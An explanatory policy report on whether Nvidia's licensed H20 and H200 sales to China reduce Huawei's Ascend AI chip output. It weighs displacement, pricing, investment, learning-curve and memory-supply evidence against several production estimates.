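# Do Nvidia Sales to China Slow or Speed Huawei's AI Chip Production?

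## The chips, the companies and the question in dispute

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, designs the Ascend line, the leading Chinese alternative. The US government has limited which Nvidia chips may go to China since 2022, and since 2025 it has alternately tightened and loosened those limits, partly because of a disagreement about how the sales affect Huawei. Nvidia and several American officials argue that the sales take business from Huawei and so slow the domestic ramp, the growth in the number and total computing power of AI chips that China makes for itself. Critics argue that Huawei would make about as many chips either way, so the sales just give China extra computing power while its own factories expand.

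### What an AI chip contains and who makes it

"Chip" can mean either a die, which is a single piece of silicon, or the finished package that a data centre buys. A finished AI chip holds several dies, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes how they fit together. One or more logic dies do the arithmetic. A logic die can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power in one package place two or more side by side. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies, sits next to them. The logic and memory both rest on an interposer, usually a thin base of silicon with thousands of very fine wires that carry data between them far faster than a circuit board could.

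The wiring matters because a logic die sits idle when it has no data to process. A chip's performance therefore depends on both its processing power and its memory bandwidth, which is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. Training a large model depends heavily on processing power. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt, and most of the work is arithmetic. In decode, it generates the answer piece by piece and has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so bandwidth limits its speed.

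Developers program these chips through a software layer, CUDA for Nvidia's and CANN for Huawei's. CANN is much less mature, so Huawei's customers probably get less performance from a chip than its specifications suggest.

Nvidia owns no chip factories. Its logic dies are made by TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), and its HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Huawei used some of the same suppliers while it could. US rules forbid Chinese firms from using overseas factories to make advanced AI chips, but TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Huawei had ordered them through intermediaries. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and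 memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The newer Ascend chips depend much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry, and on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which began 2026 with very little HBM output.

So the two supply chains now barely overlap. An H200 that Nvidia sells to the Chinese internet company Alibaba uses no SMIC wafers or CXMT memory that Huawei could have had. Any harm to Huawei from the sale would have to come from losing customers and money.

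### Five chips and a common unit

Nvidia designed the H20 in late 2023 to fit under US limits. It sharply cut the chip's computing power but kept its memory fast, which made the H20 poor for training large models and good for inference, according to *Back to the Future*, a note on US chip policy by the research firm Rhodium Group. The H200 is the full-strength chip, although it is two generations behind Nvidia's newest. Huawei's 910C joins two of the earlier 910B chips in one package, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). Huawei's 2026 models, the 950PR and 950DT, use the same die, as the company said when it presented them, but they have different memory. The 950PR probably has cheaper, slower memory that is good enough for prefill, while Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

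| Chip | Designer | Processing power (TFLOPS, dense) | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 296 (FP8) | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| H200 | Nvidia | 1,979 (FP8) | 1.00 | 4.8 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | about 780 (FP16) | 0.79 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | Huawei | 1,000 (FP8) | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Huawei | 1,000 (FP8) | 0.51 | 4.0 |

One TFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations per second. FP8 and FP16 are number formats of 8 and 16 bits, and a chip processes the shorter numbers faster. The bandwidths for the 910C and 950PR come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and the bandwidth for the 950DT comes from Epoch AI.

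The H100-equivalent puts all five chips on one scale. Its yardstick is the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, and Epoch AI calculates it like this:

H100-equivalents = the chip's dense FP8 processing power ÷ 1,979 TFLOPS

An Ascend 950 is therefore 1,000 ÷ 1,979, or 0.51 H100-equivalents. The 910C does not natively support FP8, so Epoch AI divides its FP16 figure by the H100's, which gives 780 ÷ 989, or 0.79. The H200 counts as one because it has the same processing power as the H100, though its memory is better. The total for an order is the chip's rating multiplied by the number of chips. An order of 75,000 H200s equals 75,000 H100-equivalents, and a buyer would need about 148,000 Ascend 950s, or half a million H20s, to match it on paper.

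Washington moved from allowing sales of the H20 to allowing sales of the H200, which has 6.7 times the nominal speed (1,979 TFLOPS against 296). This is in line with McGuire's "over six times". Some reports say 13 times because they divide the H200's "sparse" figure, 3,958 TFLOPS, by the H20's dense figure. The sparse figure assumes that the chip skips zeros in the data, which doubles its nominal speed, while the dense figure includes no such doubling.

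H100-equivalents don't account for memory, so they greatly understate how good the H20 is for decode. The H20 has by far the least processing power in the table, at 0.15 H100-equivalents, but its memory is as fast as the 950DT's and two and a half times as fast as the 950PR's. The unit also leaves out software, so it somewhat overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. McGuire cites a finding by researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, compared with 79 percent when measured in H100-equivalents.

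Huawei's 2026 chips have less processing power than its 2025 chip. Epoch AI attributes the drop to smaller dies. Huawei went from two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres to two of about 400, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect, so SMIC can make more working ones. McGuire sees the drop as a possible sign that SMIC struggles to make powerful AI chips in quantity, which is compatible with Epoch AI's explanation.

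### What Washington has allowed

In October 2022 the US banned exports to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020. It tightened the limits in late 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20. On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 as well, in a letter to Nvidia. It reversed that decision in July, and Nvidia announced on the 14th that it had been assured of licences. On 8 December 2025 the administration went further and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, provided the US government received 25 percent of the revenue (Wang and Delach, *Acceleration or Autonomy*). The charge is a tariff due when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

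The detour through America allows for testing required by the licensing rule that followed on 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment on US soil before export. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000. The second measure multiplies a chip's TFLOPS by the number of bits in the format; the H200 scores about 15,800. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.

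By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the department had approved more than 879,000, including some from Nvidia's rival AMD. The approvals from December 2025 through May 2026 cover 75,000 chips for Alibaba but 150,000 for Tencent, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), so the allowance was evidently not the same for every firm.

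Deliveries fell well short of approvals because Beijing restricted the imports. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping China licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter ending 25 October. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

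### Two arguments and the question between them

The case for selling, or the undercutting argument, starts from Huawei's need for customers. On this view, if Washington keeps a fixed performance limit on exports, Huawei will inherit the whole Chinese market as soon as its chips pass that limit, and will gain the revenue and experience to build better chips and sell them abroad. Nvidia's products are better and developers already know CUDA, so Chinese firms will choose them when they can. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the H20 reversal was meant to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack". Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the White House adviser David Sacks similarly defended the H200 sales as a source of revenue and of lasting dependence on American software. Some Chinese writers share the premise. Wang and Delach surveyed state media and commentary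 close to policymakers, and found a recurring worry that imported H200s would crowd out domestic chips just when those chips need scale and user feedback.

That worry also supports the other side, since it gives Beijing a reason to keep orders going to domestic chips whatever Nvidia offers. This is one half of the interim-compute argument. Analysts at Rhodium Group doubted in July 2025 that H20 sales would discourage investment in Huawei. After three years of controls, Chinese firms had learned to hedge against the next ban. A policy of selling better chips as Huawei's improve also gives China more reason to back Huawei, because Huawei's progress then forces Washington to loosen controls further. The other half is McGuire's argument that China cannot make enough AI chips to meet its own demand, so Nvidia chips meet demand that Huawei would have left unmet. In McGuire's scenario, three million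 H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. Nothing near that number arrived, but the argument also applies to smaller shipments.

Both camps can accept most of these facts. They disagree about how much Huawei would produce in a given year with Nvidia's sales compared with how much it would produce without them. Nobody can observe that difference directly, because Huawei's output in a year when Nvidia was selling shows only what happens with the sales. For instance, Epoch AI expects Ascend production to nearly double in 2026. That forecast is compatible with both arguments, because production might grow even faster without the H200, or exactly as fast.

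A single number can express the disagreement. Call it the displacement rate:

displacement rate = (domestic output without the sales − domestic output with them) ÷ computing power imported

If China imports 500,000 H200s in one year and Huawei makes 200,000 fewer Ascend 950s as a result, China loses about 100,000 H100-equivalents of domestic production. The displacement rate is 0.2, and China's net gain is about 400,000 H100-equivalents. The gain would be the full 500,000 at a rate of zero, and it would shrink to nothing at a rate of one, where the imports only replace domestic chips.

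A low rate in the first year does not refute the undercutting argument, though, because the chips are imported only once and the damage to Huawei might recur. If the loss of 100,000 recurred every year, China's gain would be gone by the end of the fifth year, and from then on the sale would have left it with less computing power overall. China would still have had the H200s to use in the meantime, which may be worth a lot in a fast-moving field. Whether a loss recurs depends on what the sale changes, which could be units sold now, factory capacity later, or the quality of chips and software.

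A firm that gets H200s may cancel an order for Ascends, but Huawei makes fewer chips only if no other buyer is waiting for them. Factory capacity responds more slowly, because SMIC and CXMT have to invest in new production lines well before those lines produce any chips. Their decisions depend on the orders and state support they expect. Wang and Delach put state support for the chip industry at as much as $70 billion. A sale in 2026 could leave Huawei's output unchanged that year but reduce it in 2029, if the sale discouraged investment that the state did not replace.

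The quality of Huawei's chips is harder to measure than the number it ships. Labs that run their models on Ascend chips find faults in CANN, Huawei's software for those chips, which Huawei can then fix. If those labs had enough H200s to use instead, they wouldn't find the faults, and Huawei might ship the same number of chips but each would be less useful.

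## How Nvidia sales could take orders and investment from Huawei

On 15 July 2025, the day after Nvidia announced that it could sell the H20 again, David Sacks defended the decision in an interview. He argued that the H20 was not one of Nvidia's best chips, but that selling it would deny Huawei a market that it could use to scale up and then compete abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). By December, Sacks was signalling doubt that the approach would work, saying that China was turning down the H200 in favour of its own chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

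Jensen Huang argues from Nvidia's own losses. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taiwan that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years. Export controls had given local firms "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, he said, according to Vaid (2025), in *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'*. Huang has kept to this line since. (He stepped down as chief executive on 12 November 2026, but the board brought him back on the 23rd, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).)

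Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a fuller version of this argument in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He warned that giving up the Chinese market lets China's chipmakers "develop scale" and build their own software ecosystem. As evidence he pointed to Nvidia's lost share, a wave of stock listings by Chinese chip firms and a record year at Huawei. Huawei's 2025 revenue was not quite a record. It was 880.9 billion yuan, according to Huawei (2026), slightly less than the 891 billion it took in 2020, before US sanctions hit its phone business hardest. The listings and the lost share are real, but Beijing was also pushing buyers towards domestic chips in those years, so they don't show how much Nvidia's loss of access helped Chinese chipmakers.

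Patel thought Huang was contradicting himself by claiming both that Nvidia would beat Huawei if it could compete and that China would have the same computing power without Nvidia. Huang answered that buyers with no better choice take the only one they have. The two claims are compatible if Huawei can raise and lower its output to match its orders. Each Nvidia sale would then displace about as much domestic computing power as it supplied, for a displacement rate close to one. Patel doubted that Huawei could fill the gap so exactly, since its chips are worse and it may not be able to make enough of them. Huang replied that China's chip industry is gigantic and that its buyers use twice as many chips.

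Later in the interview, though, Huang accepted that sales would give China computing power and said the benefits to American technology were worth it, so his case for selling doesn't depend on a displacement rate of one. The case made by ITIF, a Washington think tank that supports the sales, doesn't either. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* argues that the sales divert money from Chinese chipmakers and also fund Nvidia's next generation of chips, which is why ITIF opposed the 25 percent charge. Nvidia would have that money for research even if Huawei lost nothing.

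### Nvidia's forecast and its critics

In a 2025 report to the US government, Nvidia warned that "Huawei production and sales will soar" if Nvidia stays out of China, according to The Wire China, which reviewed the document. Nvidia also argued that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". Nvidia did not say when Huawei's sales would rise, and it left out the difference in performance between the two companies' chips.

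The report put Huawei's sales at 200,000 to 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and one million in 2025. Nvidia expected SMIC to have made more than 700,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of 2026, and to be making several million of the weaker 910Bs by 2027. Nvidia took these numbers from think tanks, consultancies and banks, and did no new modelling. The numbers are far above the 200,000 chips that the Commerce Department expected China to make in 2025, partly because of the dies that TSMC made illicitly. Rhodium Group noted that forecasts for 2025 rose to 700,000 or more when analysts counted those dies.

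Gregory Allen, an expert on chip export controls who supports them, told The Wire China that Nvidia was trying to "scare U.S. policymakers". He thinks chip counts are a poor guide to competitiveness because an Ascend does much less than an Nvidia chip. Lennart Heim, an independent chip policy researcher, objected to Nvidia's use of the stockpile, which the report put at two to three million chips. He said the stockpile is tiny compared with American companies' output, which will have reached the equivalent of more than 60 million 910Cs in 2025 and 2026. He also asked why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make so many chips at home.

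Chris McGuire compared Huawei's output with Nvidia's in computing power. Even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, which was double the most optimistic public estimates when McGuire wrote, its output would be only about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia is making more chips and its chips are improving faster.

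This is a good answer to the claim that Huawei could soon supply the world, but a weaker one to the claim that Huawei would sell more with Nvidia out of China, since a company with 5 percent of Nvidia's output can still double its sales when Nvidia leaves. Heim's question about TSMC is a stronger objection to that second claim. If Huawei resorted to ordering dies through intermediaries, it was probably short of factory capacity rather than customers, and extra customers don't help a company that already sells everything it can make.

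### From a lost order to lower output

The undercutting argument depends on a chain of events. A Chinese company that would have bought Huawei's Ascend chips buys Nvidia's instead, or Huawei cuts its price to keep the order. Either way, Huawei's revenue falls. With less money and less reason to expect future sales, it spends less on chip research and design and books less factory capacity. SMIC and CXMT then build fewer production lines. Some years later, Huawei makes fewer or worse chips than it otherwise would have.

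For the year of the sale itself, the displacement rate depends on two shares, both measured in computing power:

same-year displacement rate = share of imports that replace domestic orders × share of those lost orders that find no other buyer

The earlier example of 500,000 H200s used a rate of 0.2. That rate could arise if 60 percent of the H200s replaced Ascend orders and Huawei sold two thirds of the leftover Ascends to other customers, leaving one third unsold (0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2).

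ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the clearest case of a customer moving between Nvidia and Huawei. It bought almost no Ascend chips in 2025 but planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on them in 2026, according to TechNode (2025). That is nearly half of the $12 billion that Huawei expected from AI chips that year, a Financial Times figure cited by Arámburo of Reuters. TechNode attributes the change to the loss of H20 supply in April 2025 and a surge in the use of ByteDance's AI services.

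Losing access to Nvidia's chips therefore probably pushed ByteDance, a very large customer, towards Huawei, and a steady supply of them might have kept it away. It is unclear how much of the order depended on Nvidia's absence, since ByteDance's growing needs would have led it to buy more chips from someone anyway. The plan also came to light three weeks after Trump agreed to H200 sales, so the prospect of better chips had not ended it. If other customers would have bought the same Ascends, ByteDance's order changed who got them but not how many Huawei made.

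Nvidia and Huawei have competed on price too. In May 2024, distributors in China were selling the H20 for about 100,000 yuan per card, while Huawei's 910B cost more than 120,000, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia cuts prices on AI chips for China*. A server with eight H20s cost 1.1 to 1.3 million yuan, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 million for the Huawei version. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said the H20 cost more to make than the H100 because it had more memory, yet sold for half the price.

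Cheap H20s could have forced Huawei to cut its prices. If Huawei had taken 20,000 yuan off each of 300,000 chips to match Nvidia, it would have lost 6 billion yuan in revenue while making just as many chips. But the newspaper reported price cuts only by Nvidia, even though Huawei was charging about a fifth more for a chip with less mature software. Over six months, more than a dozen state-linked buyers had shown interest in the 910B, and only five in the H20. Price competition in this case seems to have mostly reduced Nvidia's margins. Huawei may have had more buyers than chips, or buyers who wanted a Chinese supplier even at a higher price.

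Factory capacity depends more on expected demand than on current prices. Huang told Patel that Nvidia's memory suppliers and foundries expand because he tells their chief executives how big the market will be, and because they trust Nvidia to buy what they make and sell it on. He said adding chip capacity takes two or three years and "you just need a demand signal". By the same logic, regular H200 sales would make SMIC and CXMT less confident that Huawei will order enough to fill new production lines. The comparison is imperfect, because TSMC can order the most advanced chipmaking machines while SMIC cannot, and because the Chinese state can also signal demand itself.

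### How making more chips lowers their cost

Scale could also matter through what economists call learning by doing. A factory gets better at making a product as it makes more of it: engineers find the causes of defects, and more of the dies on each wafer work. A common rule of thumb is that unit cost falls by a fixed share every time cumulative output, the total number ever made, doubles:

unit cost = starting cost × (cumulative output ÷ starting cumulative output)^log₂(1 − saving per doubling)

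If each doubling of the total cuts the cost by 20 percent, the exponent is log₂(0.8), or about −0.32. Two doublings cut the cost to 64 percent of its starting level.

Suppose Huawei has made 1.31 million chips so far, and its unit cost falls 20 percent each time its total production doubles. If it makes 1.5 million chips next year, the total reaches 2.81 million and the unit cost falls to 78 percent of its starting level. If Nvidia takes 400,000 of those sales and Huawei makes only 1.1 million, the total reaches 2.41 million and the unit cost falls to 82 percent. Each chip then costs Huawei about 5 percent more to make than it would have without the lost sales.

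That penalty is modest. At 1.5 million chips a year, Huawei would make up the missing 400,000 and reach the lower cost in a little over three months. If it lost the sales only once and made 1.5 million chips the following year either way, the cost gap would shrink to about 3 percent. If it lost 400,000 sales every year, the gap would grow to about 7 percent after the second year but would never exceed about 10.5 percent, as long as annual output stayed at 1.5 million chips without the losses and 1.1 million with them. Lost learning would seriously harm Huawei only if the saving per doubling of output were much larger, or if Nvidia took most of Huawei's sales.

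A count of Ascend chips is also only a rough measure of experience, because much of the learning happens at SMIC and CXMT. SMIC can also learn from making Huawei's phone processors, but its engineers learned very little about production from the Ascend dies that came from TSMC.

In November 2026, CXMT's chief executive, Cao Kanyu, said its unit costs had fallen because its three factories were running closer to full capacity, which spread fixed costs over more units, and because yields had improved (Zhang 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). But CXMT's revenue had grown sevenfold in a year, to 118.7 billion yuan in the third quarter, during a general shortage of memory chips. It was probably learning mostly from making ordinary memory, and demand for that doesn't depend on whether Alibaba buys Ascends or H200s.

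### How much Huawei's research depends on chip sales

Huawei's accounts suggest that its Ascend research depends only loosely on Ascend sales, so a lost order would not necessarily hurt the next generation of chips directly. Arámburo puts Huawei's 2025 AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion (roughly 54 billion yuan), about 6 percent of the company's total revenue. Huawei spent 192.3 billion yuan on research and development that year, more than three times its AI chip revenue.

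Most of Huawei's revenue comes from products other than AI chips. Phones and other consumer products brought in 39.1 percent of revenue, and the infrastructure division, which includes telecoms equipment, brought in 42.6 percent, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei FY2025*. Car technology earned about 45 billion yuan, not far short of AI chips. If Nvidia had taken a fifth of Huawei's AI chip sales in 2025, Huawei would have lost about 11 billion yuan in revenue, or less than 6 percent of its research budget. It would have lost less than that in profit, since it would also have saved the cost of making the chips.

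In the first half of 2026, Huawei showed that it will keep spending on research when profits fall. Its net profit fell by about 13 billion yuan (36 percent) to 23.8 billion, while research spending rose by about 24 billion (25.2 percent) to 121.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent* (2026). Huawei also shipped 19 percent more phones in the second quarter than a year earlier, even as the Chinese market shrank, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei's First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending*. The company says it has designed and mass-produced 381 chip models in six years, so its AI chips share design experience with many other products.

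Chip revenue still matters. Huawei's research budget covers cars, phones and telecoms as well as AI, and the company doesn't publish the share that goes to Ascend. Even if Huawei could pay for Ascend research, managers who expected Nvidia to win most of the market might move engineers to cars. Huawei also can't let profit fall by a third every year, and AI chips will matter more to its finances if their revenue reaches $12 billion in 2026. Still, Huawei has a strong reason to keep designing AI chips whatever Nvidia sells, because US sanctions have already cut it off from foreign suppliers once.

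### How investors responded to Nvidia's absence

Younger Chinese chipmakers have no phone business to fund them, so they depend much more on outside money. Moore Threads, which describes its products as alternatives to Nvidia's, raised 8 billion yuan ($1.13 billion) when it listed in Shanghai on 5 December 2025, and its shares rose 425 percent that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Challenger Moore Threads Jumps 425% in China Debut* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *Shares in Chinese Nvidia challenger surge on debut* (2025) reports that investors hoped the company could fill the gap Nvidia had left. MetaX, another chipmaker, rose 693 percent on its first day in Shanghai later that month. A third, Biren, gained 76 percent on its Hong Kong debut at the start of January 2026, compared with an average of about 23 percent for listings of that size there since 2020, as Fortune (2026) reported.

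The first-day gains went to the people who had bought the shares, and the companies received only the offering price. That price was already high. Moore Threads sold its shares at 123 times its 2024 sales, according to RTHK's *Moore the merrier as 'China's Nvidia' soars on debut* (2025), and raised more than five times the 1.5 billion yuan it expected to earn in 2025. Investors fund far more research at a company like this than customers do. If Nvidia's return made investors less optimistic, the next listing might raise much less, so the undercutting argument is stronger for the start-ups than for Huawei.

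It is unclear how much those hopes depended on Nvidia's absence. Investors valued Chinese chip stocks highly in general. RTHK reported that the Shanghai exchange's chip index traded at 118 times earnings, compared with 12 for the city's main index. Biren's strong debut also came more than three weeks after Washington had agreed to H200 sales. But by then Sacks was already saying that China was rejecting the chips, so investors may have been betting that Beijing would keep them out.

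Chinese chip stocks moved a little on news about the H200. In November 2025, after a report that the Trump administration was considering H200 sales, SMIC's shares fell by as much as 7 percent, according to *China's Xi speaks with Trump by phone, discusses Taiwan and bilateral ties*. In January 2026, Beijing signalled limits on H200 imports, and SMIC, Moore Threads and the AI chip designer Cambricon all rose, according to Munene's *Chinese Chip Stocks Advance as Beijing Signals Limits on Nvidia H200 Imports*. Both moves are consistent with the undercutting argument. But investors evidently didn't expect the H200 to ruin the industry. In November, Cambricon, which competes directly with Nvidia, fell by no more than 2 percent and then recovered, and an index of Hong Kong-listed chipmakers barely moved.

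Sales at these firms have also grown quickly. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 44 times its revenue a year earlier, according to Caixin Global (2025). Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China for the first three months of 2025, so Cambricon's growth can't all be due to Nvidia's absence. Moore Threads increased its revenue by 147 percent in the first half of 2026 and almost eliminated its losses, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Its revenue for those six months was only $257 million, while Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips over the full year.

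## How memory and manufacturing limit what Huawei can sell

Whether an order lost to Nvidia lowers Huawei's output depends on what Huawei runs out of first, customers or parts. With everything counted in finished chips:

Huawei's output = the smallest of customers' orders, logic-die supply and memory supply

While Huawei has more orders than it can fill with the parts available, losing some orders shortens its backlog but doesn't reduce the number of chips it makes.

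### Logic dies

Chip factories print dies on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively put SMIC's capacity for its most advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and expected 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. According to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, from Tom's Hardware, SMIC aims for a fivefold increase over two years to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a lower starting capacity of about 20,000.

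The number of working dies also depends on yield, the share of dies without a fatal defect, which drops exponentially as dies get larger. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those work, the yield for a die of any other size is:

yield = 0.7^(die area ÷ 137)

That gives a yield of about 35 percent for the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre die and 18 percent for the 910C's 665-square-millimetre die. A wafer has room for roughly 143 of the smaller dies or 80 of the larger ones, so SMIC would get about 50 working 950 dies from each wafer, but only 14 working 910C dies.

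Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million dies. At 50 dies per wafer, that takes about 3,500 wafers a month, which is 6 percent of SMIC's capacity if it can make 60,000 a month and 18 percent if it can make 20,000. SMIC could supply enough wafers in either case, although Huawei's phone processors compete for the same production lines. Patel and colleagues found that SMIC gave Ascend dies a fairly small share of its capacity because the smaller phone dies made better business sense. Huawei is also building its own factories.

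Until recently Huawei could also use the nearly three million dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues expected that stock to run out by about mid-2026. By their count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. A 910B has one die and a 910C has two, so the chips from those two years contained roughly two million dies, fewer than TSMC alone had supplied. So by 2025 Huawei's shortage of factory capacity, the reason it had turned to TSMC, was probably no longer what limited its chip production.

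### High-bandwidth memory

Memory was scarcer. The United States announced controls on exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues, who estimate that China bought 13 million in total. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million chips.

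Epoch AI estimates that enough of this stockpile was left for 2026 to make 430,000 more 910Cs. It assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and that one chip in five fails during packaging. On those assumptions, Huawei would have used 7.6 million stacks in late 2024 and 2025 to make about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because HBM smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save some of the stockpile.

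Chinese factories can't yet replace this memory. CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, by August 2026, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October, CXMT planned to start regular production within two months, although only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix (Popa 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume at the end of November.

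Stacking is a large part of the difficulty. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimated CXMT's yield for eight-die stacks of HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, another SemiAnalysis report. About 35 percent of the memory dies work when they leave the wafer, and about 70 percent of the output survives stacking and packaging, so the overall yield is 0.35 × 0.7, or roughly 25 percent. Raising that to 50 percent would double CXMT's HBM output from the same number of wafers.

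Smuggling fills some of the gap. US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether a packaged chip can be exported depends on its processor. Smugglers have packaging firms attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to processors too weak for data-centre use. They ship the packages to Hong Kong and carry them into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026) takes this account from a report by The Information, which relied heavily on anonymous dealers and could not establish how much memory gets through. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules.

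### Packaging and production time

Huawei's packaging partners join the logic dies and memory into one chip, and a mistake at this stage can ruin working parts. In September 2025, people familiar with Huawei's plans partly attributed the 910C's persistent shortage to the difficulty of combining its two dies, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Cambricon was making up some of the shortfall.

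An Ascend also takes about eight months to make, from starting the wafer at SMIC to finishing the packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. On that schedule, every Ascend finished in 2026 began as a wafer by about the end of April. The H200 licences that Washington had cleared by May could have left Huawei with unsold chips late in the year, but they came too late to change how many wafers SMIC started for chips due in 2026.

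### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that all the sources of memory together could support 1.5 million Ascend chips, or about 880,000 H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
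| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1.5 million | | about 880,000 |

Foreign memory supports about a third of the chips but 43 percent of the computing power, because the 910C has the highest rating. Most of that memory comes from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. To produce as much computing power in 2027, Huawei will have to replace the stockpile with Chinese HBM, more smuggled HBM or more chips that don't use HBM.

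The smuggling figure is the least certain. Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack. A Shenzhen broker quoted by Stan put the price of an HBM3E stack at about $4,000 in November, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If the distributors' prices rose similarly, they sold much less memory than Epoch AI estimated. But removing all 80,000 chips in the smuggling figure would lower the total by less than 5 percent.

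The 950PR uses slower memory that Epoch AI thinks resembles LPDDR, the kind used in phones. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large amounts, so the HBM shortage doesn't explain why Huawei set its production target for the chip at 750,000. Yield, packaging and the long production time are more likely limits. Tom's Hardware reports that demand will probably exceed the target. If demand turned out weaker, lost orders could reduce output of the 950PR even while the 950DT stayed scarce.

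### Why other estimates differ

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 chips | 250,000–300,000 910Cs, using only Chinese HBM |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 chips | 1 million chips |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 chips | 2 million chips |
| Huawei's targets, from Bloomberg | up to 1 million dies | up to 1.6 million dies |

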